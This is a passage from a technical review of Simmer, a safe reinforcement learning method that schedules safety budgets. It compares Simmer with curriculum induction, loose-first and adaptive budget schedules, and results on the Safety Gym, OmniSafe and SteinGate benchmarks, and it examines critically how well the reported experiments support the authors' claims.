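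Because the multiplier and the budget are separate variables, one method can change both. In Simmer PID-Lagrangian, the schedule sets the budget $d_k$, and the PID rule uses $d_k$ in place of $d$. For example, suppose the gains are $K_P = 0.1$, $K_I = 0.01$ and $K_D = 0$, the agent has settled at a cost of 10 under a budget of 10, and the integral is 100, so the multiplier is 1. When the budget rises to 15, the error becomes $-5$ and the integral falls to 95, so the multiplier drops to $-0.5 + 0.95 = 0.45$. This reduces the penalty on cost, so the agent incurs more of it. If the next batch averages 13, the multiplier rises to $-0.2 + 0.93 = 0.73$, and it keeps adjusting until the agent settles near 15.

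A strict starting budget also makes the multiplier grow faster at the beginning. An untrained agent with a mean cost of 60 exceeds a budget of 25 by 35 and a budget of 10 by 50, so the integral grows about 43% faster under the smaller budget. This may explain part of Simmer's effect on early violations. If so, a designer could get some of the same benefit by starting the multiplier above zero, rather than at zero as Stooke and colleagues did.

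### Curriculum induction

Sootla and colleagues name curriculum induction as the method closest to theirs. In curriculum induction, a second program, called the teacher, protects the learning agent, called the student. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) compare the teacher to a parent who fits training wheels to a child's bicycle and later takes them off.

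The teacher has a fixed set of interventions. Each has a set of trigger states and a rule for moving the student somewhere safe when it enters one of them. If the trigger states completely surround the dangerous states, the student cannot reach danger during training. Each intervention also limits how often the student may need rescuing. The learning algorithm penalises the student for exceeding that limit, so that it learns to manage without the teacher.

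The teacher learns which interventions to use, in what order, and when to switch. It trains one student from scratch, measures the student's final performance, adjusts its plan and starts again with a new student. In a grid world with icy lakes, this took 30 students.

In a second task, the student had to land a spacecraft. A "narrow" intervention confined it to a small funnel above the landing pad, and a "wide" one gave it more room. The table shows averages over ten students.

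| Training | Successful landings afterwards | Failures during training |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 90.1% | 1,228.8 |
| Narrow only | 72.4% | 1.0 |
| Wide only | 81.4% | 3.4 |
| Learned order, narrow then wide | 88.4% | 1.6 |

Nearly all of the safety here comes from the rescues. Either intervention alone cuts failures from over a thousand to a handful, and the learned order improves the final policy. Simmer has an order of budgets but no rescuer, so the episode continues if its agent exceeds the budget. The landing results therefore give little reason to expect that a schedule alone would reduce violations by a comparable amount.

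Simmer needs less preparation than curriculum induction, which requires someone to design the interventions and earlier students for the teacher to learn from. Designing the interventions may take approximate knowledge of how the environment behaves near danger. Simmer adjusts the budget while training a single agent. Sootla and colleagues recommend their own method for a new task about which little is known, and curriculum induction where a teacher's plan can carry over from another task. There is some evidence that a plan can also carry over to a different student. When Turchetta and colleagues reused the landing plan on students with noisy sensors, failures averaged 2.95, compared with 1,651.9 without a teacher. Sootla and colleagues also suggest that adding resets could improve Simmer.

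### Schedules that start loose

Several later methods change the budget in the opposite direction. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, start with a budget of $\eta d$ and lower it to $d$ over $e_{\max}$ epochs. In epoch $e$ the budget is

$$d'_e = \Big(\eta - (\eta - 1)\,\frac{\min(e,\, e_{\max})}{e_{\max}}\Big)\, d .$$

With their settings of $\eta = 2$, $d = 25$ and $e_{\max} = 50$, the budget starts at 50 and falls to 37.5 after 25 epochs and to 25 after 50 epochs. The schedule takes up 1.5 million of the 10 million training steps.

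Their method multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on $x$, the cost so far in the episode plus a neural network's estimate of the cost still to come:

$$w(x) = \frac{b^{d}}{b^{d}-1}\,\big(1 - b^{\,x-d}\big).$$

With $b = 3$ and a budget of 25, the weight is about 0.67 at $x = 24$, 0 at 25 and $-2$ at 26, so a small error in the estimate can turn a good reward into a penalty. Zhang and Guo start with a loose budget partly because the network's estimates are poor early in training. While the budget is 50, an estimate of 26 leaves the weight at almost exactly 1. They also start loose because an agent under a tight limit may settle into a safe region before it has explored enough to learn the task.

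On six Safety Gym tasks, the method kept costs close to the limit and earned more reward than PPO-Lagrangian, which combines PPO with the plain multiplier. It also earned more than a method that stops updating its value estimates in potentially unsafe states. Without the loose start, the agent earned less reward early in training on the easier of two navigation tasks. On the harder one, it earned clearly less and its results varied more. These results are averages of only three runs, but they fit the claim that a loose start helps the agent learn the task.

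Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, have a different reason for moving the target. Their method replaces PID control with active disturbance rejection control, which treats noise and changes in the policy as one disturbance, estimates it and compensates for it. With suitable settings the update reduces to PID-Lagrangian or to the plain method. The controller follows a target that starts at the agent's current cost $C_0$, changing at its current rate $v_0$, and moves smoothly to $d$:

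$$r(t) = d + (C_0 - d)\,e^{-ct} + \big(v_0 + c\,(C_0 - d)\big)\,t\,e^{-ct}.$$

If the cost starts at 65 with an initial rate of change of zero, the budget is 25 and the speed $c$ is 0.1, the target is about 54 at $t = 10$, 33 at $t = 30$ and 27 at $t = 50$. The multiplier never has to remove the whole excess at once. Zhang and colleagues argue that having to do so causes cost spikes and oscillations.

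They report up to 74% fewer violations. That figure matches the best setting in a sweep of one gain on a simulated racing-car task, where the violation rate during training was 20.43%, compared with 79.25% for PID-Lagrangian. In their main comparison on that task, also with PPO, the rate fell from 72.30% to 47.08%, a 35% reduction.

The ablation is more relevant to Simmer. The violation rate on the racing task was 65.40% with a constant target and 33.08% with the moving target. When the target tightened at speeds of 0.05 and 0.1, the rate was about 34% and 33%, but at 0.25 it was 62.83%, almost as high as with the constant target. So a loose start can also reduce violations during training, at least in this task with this controller.

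### The objection to preset schedules

*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) also starts with a loose budget, but uses the agent's results to set the next one. The method alternates between two stages. In one, the agent maximizes reward within the current budget. In the other, it minimizes cost without giving up that reward, and the cost it reaches becomes the new budget. If the process settles at a budget $d_{\text{old}}$ that differs from the desired budget $d$, the method changes it by $k_p(d - d_{\text{old}})$. With $k_p = 0.5$ and a desired budget of 25, a budget stuck at 33 would move to 29. When this change tightens the budget, the method also moves the policy to the nearest one that satisfies the new limit.

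Ma and colleagues cite Simmer as an example of choosing budgets by intuition. They object that such schedules rely heavily on an expert to plan the budgets before training and don't guarantee performance when the budget changes.

The first complaint applies fully to Simmer PID-Lagrangian's fixed schedule and partly to PI Simmer, which still needs a reference schedule. It mostly doesn't apply to Q Simmer. The designer must still choose a lowest budget at which the agent can do the task, and both schedulers have settings to tune. Ma and colleagues' method also requires the designer to choose a starting budget and a value for $k_p$.

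The objection about guarantees is valid, and Sootla and colleagues list the lack of provable safety among Simmer's limitations. But the alternative's guarantee is weak. Ma and colleagues bound how much reward the agent can lose from one round to the next, but the bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a limit of 0.01 on how far the policy may move in one update, the bound allows a loss of roughly $1{,}400\,\epsilon$ per update, where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected gain or loss from the new policy's actions in any state. Ma and colleagues leave to future work any guarantees for the stage that moves the policy.

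Their experiments support adapting the budget more than they support loosening it. On a simulated walking robot with eight kinds of cost, their method scored 0.93, compared with 0.86 for a preset loose-to-tight schedule and 0.85 for a fixed budget, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03. The preset schedule gained almost nothing over the fixed budget, but because it started loose, this result doesn't test Simmer's strict start. Results on the Safety Gymnasium tasks (a successor to Safety Gym) were mixed. The method earned the most reward on both car tasks, but on one task with a simple point robot it used only 1.12 of its budget of 25 and earned less reward than three of its four rivals.

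### Strict first or loose first

Much of the disagreement over direction comes from different aims. Simmer is meant to reduce the harm done while the agent learns. Ma and colleagues explicitly set that aim aside and accept some violations during training in exchange for a better final policy.

Safety Gym episodes last 1,000 steps, so Simmer's three stages below the target cover about 32,000 episodes, with an average budget of 15. An agent that used its full budget in every episode would incur about 320,000 fewer units of cost than under a constant budget of 25. Zhang and Guo's schedule covers 1,500 episodes and would permit about 19,000 more units than a constant 25. If each unit is a real collision, only the strict start makes sense. If training takes place in a simulator and only the finished policy will be used in the real world, the extra collisions do no harm, and a loose start may help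 the agent find routes that a strict budget would rule out.

The moving target of Zhang and colleagues doesn't fit neatly into this division. It starts at the agent's current cost, so it doesn't give an untrained agent room to incur more. If the agent started below the budget, the target would start low and rise, as Simmer's does. The method's success suggests that the size of the gap between the agent's behaviour and the current target may matter as much as the direction in which the target moves. Starting with a strict budget widens that gap for an untrained agent, which could cause the overshoot that Zhang and colleagues' target avoids, although PID control should damp some of it.

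The plans learned in curriculum induction also loosened on one task and tightened on another. For the lander, the teacher started with the narrow funnel and then gave the student more room. On the icy lake, it started with gentle resets that put the student back one step, then switched to stricter ones that sent it back to the beginning. The best direction may therefore depend on the task. The ablations of the loose-first methods compare a loose start with a fixed budget, so they don't show whether a loose start would beat a strict one.

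More recent work keeps the remaining budget in the state without scheduling it. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) trains the agent on a fixed dataset and restricts it to actions whose expected future cost fits the remaining budget. The budget is adjusted after each random outcome so that at least one such action always exists. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) replaces a changing multiplier with the running total of violations, kept in the state, and proves that lost reward and total violation both grow roughly with the square root of the number of steps.

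## What the experiments found

Sootla and colleagues ran four groups of tests. The first three vary the budget schedule and the safety state separately. The last and largest, on Safety Gym, changes both at once, so an improvement there wouldn't show which of the two helped.

### The pendulum with an almost-sure constraint

In the first task, the agent swings a pendulum up and balances it. The agent incurs a safety cost while the pole is between −25 and 75 degrees from upright, which encourages it to swing the pole up from the other side. That range includes the upright position, so balancing the pole uses some of the safety budget too.

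Sootla and colleagues compared PI Simmer and Q Simmer with ordinary Sauté RL, using PPO for all three. Since both schedulers run on top of Sauté RL, the comparison isolates the effect of the schedule. Both schedulers had clearly fewer episodes that exceeded the safety budget than Sauté RL. PI Simmer had the fewest, helped by a reference schedule that Q Simmer did not have.

Neither scheduler removed the burst of violations at the start of training, but violations stayed low afterward. Sootla and colleagues consider such a burst inevitable for a model-free learner.

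Simmer presents these results as curves and doesn't give a table of counts or the number of seeds (independent training runs with different random numbers). The test also lacks a useful control, Sauté RL with a constant but smaller budget. Suppose an agent tends to overshoot its budget by 5. Training it on a budget of 20 would keep it within a limit of 25, whether or not the budget later rose. A scheduler trains the agent on smaller budgets for part of the run, so some of its benefit may come from an ordinary safety margin.

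### The pendulum with an average constraint

The second test used the same pendulum with a limit on the mean cost. Sootla and colleagues trained three versions of PPO-Lagrangian: one unmodified, one with the safety state, and one with both the safety state and a schedule. They used three seeds and averaged costs and returns (total reward per episode) over a hundred episodes.

PPO-Lagrangian on its own had trouble converging. With the safety state, its mean cost almost never exceeded the budget. Adding the schedule reduced violations further overall, but at a budget of 35 the violation rate was about the same with or without it. Because there was little left to improve once the safety state was added, the authors consider PI Simmer and Q Simmer potentially redundant for average constraints.

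All three versions used the same settings, mostly the defaults of a code library. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could improve the plain version. The test therefore shows that the safety state can help a poorly tuned learner. This supports the practical argument for the safety state and is consistent with the theorem on memoryless policies.

### A hazard in front of the goal

The third test comes closest to separating the two parts of Simmer for average constraints. A simulated point robot must reach a goal with a large, fixed hazard in front of it. Sootla and colleagues trained PID-Lagrangian with and without the safety state, first on constant budgets and then on a budget that rose through 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 at equal intervals. They used the same controller gains throughout, and each curve averages three runs.

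With constant budgets, the safety state made training steadier and helped the agent meet its constraint more consistently across budgets. The rising budget also made training steadier, even without the safety state. Using both worked best, although Simmer describes the safety state's contribution in that case only as an extra boost.

Either part can help PID-Lagrangian on this task, and the schedule alone can provide much of the improvement in stability. Three runs on one fixed layout are weak evidence for how the two would compare elsewhere. Stooke and colleagues say that in the standard Safety Gym tasks, by contrast, the hazards move to random positions at the start of each episode.

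### Six Safety Gym tasks

The main experiments used a point robot and a car robot on three tasks each: reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box. Sootla and colleagues ran five seeds per task. Simmer PID-Lagrangian followed the fixed schedule, which raised the safety budget from 10 to 25, and the main baseline was PID-Lagrangian.

Both methods earned much higher returns than four others, including CPO (constrained policy optimization) and LAMBDA, which learns a model of its environment. But the authors took the figures for CPO and two plain Lagrangian methods from the LAMBDA paper, so those methods didn't go through the same tuning. CarGoal1 was the only car task for which they had results for the other methods.

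The comparison with PID-Lagrangian is more informative. The table gives averages over the last 15 epochs. The cost rate is the total safety cost since training began divided by the number of steps taken. It is shown in hundredths, so 1.77 means 0.0177 units of cost per step. Each pair lists Simmer PID-Lagrangian first and PID-Lagrangian second.

| Task | Return | Final mean cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
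| PointGoal1 | 25.24 / 26.23 | 24.64 / 25.55 | 1.77 / 2.51 |
| PointButton1 | 10.36 / 10.50 | 24.37 / 23.98 | 1.83 / 2.56 |
| PointPush1 | 10.27 / 10.50 | 25.93 / 23.55 | 1.77 / 2.28 |
| CarGoal1 | 23.97 / 27.46 | 25.31 / 22.68 | 1.78 / 2.55 |
| CarButton1 | 1.93 / 1.09 | 25.95 / 24.98 | 1.81 / 2.55 |
| CarPush1 | 8.01 / 6.74 | 17.60 / 19.41 | 1.44 / 2.01 |

Sootla and colleagues conclude that Simmer PID-Lagrangian beats every baseline on both cost and cost rate. This is true of cost rate on all six tasks, but at the end of training Simmer's mean cost is lower on only two, PointGoal1 and CarPush1. On three of the other four, it is slightly above the limit of 25.

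Most of these differences in final cost are smaller than the standard deviations, which range from about 3 to 7, so they don't show that Simmer's final policies are less safe either. Simmer's return is lower on four tasks, but only the gap on CarGoal1 is large. On PointPush1, both averages combine seeds that reached a return of about 15 with seeds that reached only about 5. The authors think the weaker seeds got stuck in local maxima, where small changes to the policy no longer raise the return.

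### How much the schedule explains

The budgets alone predict most of the difference in cost rate. The controller of Stooke and colleagues works with undiscounted episode costs, so an agent that spends exactly 25 in each 1,000-step episode has a cost rate of $25/1000 = 0.025$, or 2.5 in the table's units. If Simmer trains for equal periods on budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25 and spends exactly what each allows, its rate is

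$$\frac{10 + 15 + 20 + 25}{4 \times 1000} = 0.0175,$$

or 1.75 in the table. That is 30% lower. The measured reduction was between 28% and 30% on five tasks and 22% on PointPush1, where PID-Lagrangian spent less than its budget allowed.

The calculation assumes that the final stage lasts 200 epochs like the others, for a total of 800. This assumption fits the measurements better than a final stage of 400 epochs, which would give a predicted rate of 1.90, higher than Simmer's measured rate on every task.

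Almost any method that keeps its costs near its budget would get the same reduction in cost rate from this schedule, with or without the safety state. The lower cost rate is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned to explore more safely in any way beyond keeping to the budget. The cost rate is also a poor measure of the initial burst, because 35 extra units of cost in every episode of the first ten epochs would raise the final rate by only about 0.04 in the table's units.

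No Safety Gym experiment separates the effect of the schedule from that of the safety state. Separating them would require testing at least two more versions of PID-Lagrangian, one with only the schedule and one with only the safety state. Sootla and colleagues also tuned the controller gains for each task, and the proportional gain differs between Simmer and the baseline on three of the six tasks. On the other three, PointButton1, PointPush1 and CarButton1, the gains are identical and the cost rate still falls by 22% to 29%, so the gains can't be the main explanation for the reduction.

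The baseline may also have had some memory. The PID-Lagrangian agent of Stooke and colleagues includes an LSTM, a neural network layer that carries information forward from earlier steps. Sootla and colleagues built on that agent's code and changed few of its defaults. If they kept the LSTM, the baseline agent could partly work out its past costs from the hazards it had passed, so the safety state would add less.

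### The price in training steps

Four equal stages of about 10.6 million steps each take 42.6 million steps in total. At the rates measured on PointGoal1, Simmer would accumulate a total cost of about 754,000 units over a run of that length, and PID-Lagrangian would accumulate about 1,069,000.

That comparison favours Simmer because it gives both methods the same number of steps. A designer who trained directly on a budget of 25 might stop sooner. A single stage at that budget allows about 266,000 units of cost, whereas Simmer's first three stages allow about 479,000 before the agent trains on the target budget. If PID-Lagrangian could learn a good policy in one stage, it would incur less total cost despite its higher cost rate. The final averages don't show how quickly it learned, so it is unclear which method reaches a given level of performance with less total cost, the comparison that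 matters most for a real robot.

### The OmniSafe benchmark

OmniSafe's benchmark, which uses a cost limit of 25, provides independent evidence about the automatic scheduler. PPOSaute is the library's version of Sauté RL with PPO, so comparing it with PPOSimmerPID nearly isolates the scheduler's effect. PPOLag is PPO-Lagrangian, and CPPOPID is PPO with PID-Lagrangian. Each cell shows reward, then cost, with standard deviations.

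| Task | PPOSimmerPID | PPOSaute | PPOLag | CPPOPID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3188 ± 33; 17.1 ± 0.5 | 2411 ± 241; 18.9 ± 2.4 | 2982 ± 682; 13.5 ± 14.6 | 2183 ± 1301; 14.1 ± 10.3 |
| Swimmer | 78 ± 40; 1.0 ± 1.9 | 36 ± 4; 3.4 ± 1.4 | 65 ± 18; 28.0 ± 4.1 | 91 ± 63; 19.1 ± 8.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 8.5 ± 7.2; 19.0 ± 25.6 | 7.1 ± 5.4; 21.7 ± 29.1 | 13.3 ± 9.3; 21.7 ± 32.1 | 10.6 ± 2.5; 30.7 ± 7.5 |
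| PointGoal1 | 8.3 ± 6.0; 25.3 ± 31.9 | 7.1 ± 5.9; 20.0 ± 21.9 | 13.0 ± 7.0; 25.8 ± 35.0 | 8.4 ± 3.4; 25.7 ± 7.8 |
| PointButton1 | −2.0 ± 1.4; 12.8 ± 7.8 | −1.5 ± 1.0; 22.6 ± 13.9 | 4.6 ± 4.7; 20.8 ± 35.8 | 1.2 ± 1.0; 29.4 ± 12.1 |

In six of the tasks, including Walker2d and Swimmer, a simulated body must move forward without exceeding a speed limit. PPOSimmerPID had a lower mean cost than PPOSaute on all six and a higher reward on five, although the gain in reward was large only on Walker2d and Swimmer. On Walker2d it also had the highest reward of the four methods in the table and by far the steadiest results.

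Results were worse on the navigation tasks. On PointGoal1, PPOSimmerPID's mean cost of 25.3 is above the limit, so at least some episodes broke the almost-sure constraint. Some probably broke it by a wide margin, since the standard deviation is 31.9. On PointButton1, the agent stayed well under the limit on average but earned a negative reward, so it hardly learned the task. PPOSimmerPID earned more reward than PPOSaute on five of the eight navigation tasks and had lower costs on five, but most of the differences are small compared with the spread.

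One likely reason for the contrast is that a walking robot controls its own speed, so it can use its budget gradually and stop when little is left. In the navigation tasks, the cost depends on where the hazards are, which the safety state doesn't include.

PPOEarlyTerminated, a simpler method that ends the episode once the agent has used up its budget, did better on some of these tasks. It earned rewards of 16.0 on PointGoal1 and 7.5 on PointButton1, with mean costs of 19.2 and 24.3. Ending an episode early is easy in a simulator, but a real robot can't always stop safely in the middle of a task.

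These results neither replicate nor refute the paper's Safety Gym result, because PPOSimmerPID is a different algorithm from Simmer PID-Lagrangian and its run ends before the paper's schedule would first change the budget. Sootla and colleagues also tried four integral gains and six proportional gains, while OmniSafe ran its algorithms on default settings. The benchmark table gives only final reward and cost, so it can't show whether the scheduler made training safer.

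PID-Lagrangian's results show how much these conditions matter. On PointGoal1 it scored 26.23 in the Simmer paper and 8.43 in the OmniSafe benchmark, with a final cost close to 25 in both. Simmer's low navigation scores in the benchmark could therefore be largely due to the benchmark's set-up, which also includes a newer version of the tasks.

### Simmer against SteinGate

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested Simmer as a baseline for its own method, which compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution of acceptable costs. While the two are close enough, the agent learns to earn more reward. Otherwise, it ignores reward and learns only to reduce cost.

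The comparison used OmniSafe's Simmer with TRPO instead of PPO. The settings were six seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. Chemingui and colleagues measured the share of episodes that stayed within the limit during the last fifth of training, and the average return of those episodes. Each cell gives the share, then the return.

| Task | Simmer | Sauté RL | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
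| PointGoal1 | 85.8%; 12.33 | 56.3%; 14.26 | 98.7%; 9.77 |
| CarGoal1 | 69.8%; 15.62 | 57.5%; 17.54 | 99.8%; 12.65 |
| PointCircle1 | 91.5%; 40.80 | 99.2%; 41.25 | 99.2%; 46.15 |
| CarCircle1 | 97.7%; 14.51 | 99.8%; 14.31 | 99.7%; 16.77 |

Late in training, Simmer still exceeded the limit in 14% of episodes on PointGoal1 and 30% on CarGoal1. It did better than Sauté RL, which struggled on both tasks, but these rates are far too high for a constraint meant to hold almost surely. On the two Circle tasks, the robot earns reward for following a circular path and incurs costs for leaving a safe region. Sauté RL already did well there, and adding the scheduler slightly reduced the share of episodes that stayed within the limit.

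Chemingui and colleagues write that SteinGate consistently earns higher returns within the limit than Simmer and Sauté RL. Their figures support this only on the Circle tasks. On both Goal tasks, Simmer's compliant episodes earned more than SteinGate's, but SteinGate kept far more of its episodes within the limit. The return figures leave out every episode that broke the constraint, so CPO's return of 19.21 on PointGoal1, the highest of any method there, comes from the 26% of its episodes that complied.

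Simmer ran on default settings here too. Each epoch on the Goal tasks had only 16 episodes, compared with about 53 in the original Safety Gym experiments, so the scheduler's measure of cost was noisier. The learning algorithm also matters. In OmniSafe's benchmark, the TRPO version of Simmer had returns of 11.6 on PointGoal1 and 15.1 on CarGoal1, close to those above, while the PPO version had returns of only 8.3 and 8.5.

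On the speed-limit tasks, Chemingui and colleagues found that Simmer and Sauté RL often ran close to the cost limit during training and sometimes exceeded it. OmniSafe's trained Simmer policies had mean costs of about 17 or less on the same kind of task. The two results are compatible, because a policy that ends up well below the limit may still have exceeded it during training.
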